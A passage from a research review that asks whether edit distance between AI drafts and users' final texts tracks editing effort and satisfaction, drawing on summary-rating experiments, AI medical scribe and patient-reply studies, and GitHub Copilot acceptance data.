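provided that the errors are independent and have nothing to do with which agent wrote the draft. Suppose $\sigma$ is 60 seconds and $r$ is 0.6. The error is 48 seconds for one draft, but only about 5 seconds for the difference between averages over 200 drafts. A predicted difference of 20 seconds a draft would then be very unlikely to result from chance. With $r$ at 0.8, the error in the difference would be 3.6 seconds, which is an improvement that one could also get by running about 80% more drafts at $r = 0.6$.

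A correlation of 0.6 between edit distance and effort should be enough to rank agents if there are hundreds of drafts, the gap between the agents is large, and people make similar kinds of edits to both agents' drafts. The last condition matters most, and more drafts can't compensate if it isn't met. Suppose agent A adds an unnecessary 80-token paragraph to every email, which takes 5 seconds to delete. Agent B instead gets two figures wrong in each email, which adds about 2 tokens to the edit distance but takes 4 minutes of checking. B ranks far ahead on edit distance, although its emails take much longer to fix, and adding more emails would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. The correlation could still be 0.7 or more if most of the edits in the logs were ordinary rewording.

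Estimating minutes saved is harder, because a correlation would be the same whether people took a tenth of a second or ten seconds for each token. Reading time also makes the percentage drop in edit distance overstate the time saved. If an email takes 60 seconds to read and each changed token takes half a second, reducing the edit distance from 150 to 50 tokens cuts the distance by 67% but the time only from 135 to 85 seconds, or 37%. Similarly, in Karimova and colleagues' translation experiment, the edit rate was 14% lower but the time was only about 4% lower.

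A correlation, however high, therefore can't convert tokens into minutes on its own. Researchers would have to time the intended users on drafts from each agent, including drafts they leave unchanged, and use those times to estimate how many seconds each token of editing takes. That could give a reasonable estimate of the average time saved across many drafts. For a single draft, edit distance would need a correlation of about 0.87 with editing time even to halve the error of guessing the average time, and no measure in these studies reached that.

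## Ratings and deployed products, and whether edit distance tracks satisfaction

Even a perfect measure of editing effort might not show what users think of a draft. A user may like a draft that needed a lot of work, or send one they dislike without changing it. To find out how often this happens, researchers need the user's edits and opinion of each draft, and few studies have collected both.

### Ratings and edits of the same draft

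In Gröner and Chiou's experiment, participants rated how well each summary fit its audience, either children or managers, from 0 to 100, then edited it for that audience. The ratings had a correlation of −0.32 with normalized edit distance and 0.37 with BERTScore.

The researchers calculated both correlations within people, so it doesn't matter that some participants give higher ratings than others. People edited a summary only slightly less when they had rated it higher than their other summaries. Edit distance accounts for about 10% of the variation in a person's ratings. If both measures followed a bell curve, the less edited of two summaries picked at random from the same person would have the higher rating about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

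There are several possible reasons for such a weak link.

- *Low-effort acceptance.* Someone may rate a summary 40 and leave it alone anyway. The participants from Prolific received $6 for the whole task, so they earned nothing extra by editing.
- *Heavy editing of a liked draft.* Someone may rate a summary 85 and then delete half of it, because managers are supposed to understand it in 30 seconds.
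- *Noisy ratings.* The same person might give the same summary 60 on one day and 75 on another, which weakens any correlation.

Noise in the ratings alone is unlikely to explain why the correlation is only −0.32. If the true correlation between edit distance and people's opinions were −0.8, noise would have to make up 84% of the variation in ratings to weaken it that much.

When Gröner and Chiou added back the 16 people who had left the first summary unedited, the correlation with BERTScore rose to 0.49. This could mean that many of them really were satisfied with their drafts. But the degrees of freedom reported for this figure fit an ordinary correlation across all 460 summaries, which also reflects differences between people. A participant who rates every summary 90 and edits none can raise an ordinary correlation, but has no effect on one calculated within people. The 0.49 may therefore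 not be comparable with the earlier correlation.

Average ratings agreed with edit distance better than single ratings did. People rated the summaries for managers about 22 points higher than those for children and edited them less. Edit distance may therefore detect a large difference in suitability between two sets of drafts, even though it is a poor guide to one person's opinion of one draft. But this is only one comparison, and the participants were judging texts for an imaginary audience.

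Ratings are also limited because they show how satisfied someone is, but not whether a closer look would change their mind. Participants in Baumler and colleagues' study thought their edited texts represented their style well, although the measurements suggested that the texts were still closer to the language model's style than to their own.

### Drafts that nobody edits

Deployed products avoid the problem of assigned preferences because people use them for their own work. The best recent evidence comes from medicine, where many clinicians now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. In *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated*, Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues (2026) analyzed how clinicians at a Swedish healthcare provider edited these drafts.

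The scribe had produced 376,596 notes, and 138,196 of them (37%) had no recorded edits, although the paper also gives a figure of about 42%. Conversations with users suggested that clinicians had put some of these notes into the medical record unchanged, edited others after transferring them there, and abandoned others to write their own. The researchers didn't have the data to tell these cases apart.

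The main analysis leaves out unedited notes and gives a median editing time of 84 seconds for each clinician's first two months with the scribe. Counting unedited notes as zero seconds lowers the median to 20 seconds. The apparent amount of editing depends heavily on whether an unedited note counts as a success, a failure or a note edited elsewhere.

Drafted replies to patients' messages have the same problem. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses* covers 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the drafts. The system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that never received a reply, so most drafts stayed unedited because nobody was going to answer the message.

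An edit distance of zero is easier to interpret from a simulated editor than from a product's log, because the acceptance check requires the simulated editor to state that the draft is suitable. A product would need to record at least whether the user sent or filed the text. Preferably, it would also occasionally ask users how well the text suited them, because even a draft sent unchanged may only have been good enough.

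### What clinicians change and why

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) includes editing data for 960 notes from a trial of one AI scribe in California. The scribe's vendor divided the number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions by the length of the final note, which is close to normalized edit distance. The median was 9.0%, and doctors left 14.9% of the notes unedited. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, so a difference between two scribes could easily reflect which doctors used them rather than how good the scribes were.

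The doctors also checked 356 drafts for safety problems, such as omissions and invented details. The ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4% but reported no safety concerns in the 26 drafts they checked. Family doctors changed a median of only 8.3%, although some of their drafts had low safety scores. There were only three specialists, and the edits and ratings came from different samples of notes. Still, the specialists' heavy editing doesn't seem to reflect serious faults in the drafts.

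In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors mostly added text. The median draft had 168 words, and doctors added a median of 50 words and deleted a median of 0. Many of Gröner and Chiou's participants, however, only cut sentences. A large edit distance can therefore mean that a draft left out something the user needed or that it contained too much.

In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 713 edits to 200 notes by 73 clinicians. About 40% of the edits involved tests, procedures or orders, 30% symptoms, 27% medication and 26% diagnoses, and an edit could belong to several categories. Only 7.2% involved language style. That figure is probably too low, because the researchers had no category for shortening or reorganizing text, which they found clinicians often did.

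These edits are very different from those of PRELUDE's simulated editor, which revises drafts to fit a style. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, a clinician changes the dose of Keppra, an epilepsy drug, from "one pump" to "500 mg". The edit is important, but an agent could use almost nothing from it in the next patient's note.

In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 users of one scribe about why they edit its notes. Seventeen mentioned correcting inaccuracies, such as a spouse's organ transplant that the scribe had attributed to the patient. Twenty-five mentioned billing, legal or evidence requirements. One clinician had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", in case the diagnosis turned out differently. Cancer specialists added consent details that insurers require but that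 clinicians wouldn't naturally say to a patient.

A draft can therefore describe the visit accurately and still need editing. Some clinicians accept this. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology*, one clinician called a scribe very valuable and planned to keep using it, but also said that it couldn't produce a final note suitable for billing. Edit distance would count the extra editing against the scribe but wouldn't measure the clinician's satisfaction with it.

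### Less burden without much time saved

In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, doctors spent 13.6 fewer minutes per day writing notes, or about 68 minutes over a five-day week, according to the record system's logs. Most doctors, however, reported saving hours of work a week outside clinic time. They also reported a lower workload from writing notes, although symptoms of burnout didn't change significantly. The gap between logged and reported time savings is harder to explain because the logs included only frequent users of the scribe, who should have saved the most time, while the survey included everyone in the trial.

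Drafted replies save even less. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, studied 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital. Clinicians could start from GPT-4's draft or from a blank reply, and they chose the draft 58% of the time. But only about a quarter of all replies started from a draft and kept a substantial part of its wording, which the researchers defined as a word match of at least 10%.

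The table compares these replies with those that clinicians started from scratch. All figures are medians, so the two stages don't add up to the total.

| | Blank reply | Draft largely discarded | Draft with at least 10% match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading before starting the reply | 34 s | 54 s | 53 s |
| Writing or editing | 88 s | 100 s | 74 s |
| Total | 157 s | 171 s | 153 s |
| Length of the reply sent | 34 words | 37 words | 54 words |

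A useful draft saved writing time, but clinicians spent about as much extra time reading before they started. They did send longer replies in the same total time, which may have been better for patients, but the study didn't measure that or whether clinicians found the work easier. The comparison may also favor the drafts, because clinicians could choose a blank reply whenever a draft looked poor. A log of edits would leave out these blank replies, although they are the clearest sign that someone didn't want the draft.

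Other studies also find that reply drafts save little time. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes an NYU study in which drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds per reply, though reviewing and editing might cancel out that gain. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations, which found that drafts could add editing work. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers several hundred studies, 35 of them on reply drafts. It reports inconsistent time savings in real use, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

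Results from simulated consultations look more favorable. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, scribes reduced the time clinicians spent on documentation by 69.1%, but did not significantly shorten the consultations overall.

Most studies of clinical products have no comparison group, so it is hard to tell whether the product caused any improvement. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of users reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. Some of that drop could have come from a quieter month or the attention of being in a trial.

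A randomized trial avoids this problem. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, describes one by Lukac and colleagues with 238 doctors. Those given either of two scribes reported a significantly lower task load than those who worked as usual. Across the reviewed studies, though, the effect on documentation time was too uncertain to tell whether scribes reduced it. The evidence that scribes make work feel easier is therefore stronger than the evidence that they save time.

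This may be partly because people like a scribe for reasons unrelated to its text. In Sanmark and colleagues' survey, clinicians' average rating of how present they felt with patients rose from 3.73 to 4.33 out of 5. A doctor who no longer has to type during a consultation may like the scribe even if its notes need a lot of editing.

Sanmark and colleagues also tested whether clinicians who edited less were more satisfied. Clinicians whose median editing time was a minute shorter reported about 0.18 points more improvement in administrative stress on a five-point scale. Editing time didn't significantly predict how present clinicians felt with patients, or how much time they thought they had saved. This is some evidence that less editing goes with less stress, but the effect is small, and clinicians had to recall their stress from before they used the scribe. The result is also for editing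 time, which is only moderately correlated with edit distance.

The survey left out clinicians who had given up early, because it required at least three months of using the scribe and more than 100 notes, among other conditions. Only 517 of the 1,295 clinicians in the log qualified, and 177 answered. Given this selection, it is unsurprising that 91.5% of them wanted to continue. In the emergency department study, 20 of the 63 doctors with access to the scribe used it. If people who dislike a product's drafts stop using it, average edit distance may fall and average satisfaction may rise without any change in the drafts.

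### When light editing means missed errors

The doctors in Taylor and colleagues' study found errors with a risk of serious harm in 5.3% of the drafts they checked. One draft stated that a patient had diabetes when they didn't, and another added an instruction to take aspirin for ankle pain. Deleting a few words would correct either error, so the edit distance would be very small.

If the doctor misses the error, the edit distance is lower still. The doctors in this study were looking for errors, so their findings don't show how many they would have missed in ordinary work. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The review adds that omissions may be particularly hard to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong.

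People may also trust a suggestion more than they should. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. A tired doctor editing a note might similarly miss a wrong dose in a convincing sentence, though editing a note is a different task from rating a scan.

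Satisfaction ratings can miss the same errors that edit distance misses. A doctor who doesn't notice an error will leave it in the draft and may also rate the draft highly. Edit distance and satisfaction would then agree, and both would make the draft look better than it is. Training an agent on either measure wouldn't discourage mistakes that users overlook.

### Acceptance and later edits in code completion

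In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) studied GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. They matched 2,047 survey responses to four weeks of usage data and averaged each person's agreement with 12 statements, such as "I am more productive when using GitHub Copilot".

The researchers expected later edits to matter, because someone who accepts a suggestion and then has to fix it has wasted time. They therefore recorded how many accepted suggestions were unchanged after various intervals, and how many were "mostly unchanged", meaning within a Levenshtein distance of less than 33% from the original.

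The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with perceived productivity. On average, people accepted about 27% of the suggestions they saw.

| Measure | Correlation | |
|---|---|---|
| Share of suggestions accepted | 0.24 | |
| | **After 30 seconds** | **After 10 minutes** |
| Share of suggestions accepted and still mostly unchanged | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Share of suggestions accepted and still unchanged | 0.21 | 0.17 |
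| Share of *accepted* suggestions still mostly unchanged | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Share of *accepted* suggestions still unchanged | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The measures in the last two rows, which separate later edits from acceptance, have almost no correlation with perceived productivity. People differed little in how often accepted suggestions stayed mostly unchanged, which could be one reason, but the share that stayed completely unchanged varied more and predicted it no better. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that a rough template to work from can be as valuable as a perfect but obvious line that saves a few keystrokes. That would be another case of people liking a draft they go on to edit.

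Acceptance wasn't a strong predictor either, accounting for only about 6% of the variation in perceived productivity. Programmers can also rewrite a suggestion after accepting it, so their acceptance isn't quite the same as acceptance in PRELUDE, where an accepted draft has no edits. Rejecting a line of code is much easier than writing an email from scratch, so later edits may matter more for longer texts.

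The study compares users of a single product, so it doesn't show whether people would prefer an assistant with a higher acceptance rate. All its authors worked at GitHub, and only about 12% of the people they emailed gave usable responses. Programmers who had given up on Copilot were probably less likely to answer. Programmers can also feel more productive without working faster. Ziegler and colleagues cite an experiment in which programmers liked Copilot but didn't finish their tasks measurably sooner.

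They also warn against treating acceptance as the goal. If Copilot split each suggestion in two and offered the halves one after the other, users would probably accept both halves of the good ones without rejecting many more suggestions. The acceptance rate would rise, but the user would get the same code with more interruptions.

Fang and colleagues' 2026 writing experiment used a much newer model and fits the older results, since higher acceptance went with work that felt easier. It compared different assistants, which Ziegler and colleagues' study couldn't do, but it didn't test whether how much people edited after accepting text predicted their ratings. HALIE comes closer to testing this. The model whose drafts people edited least was also the one they found most helpful, but four models are too few to establish a general pattern.
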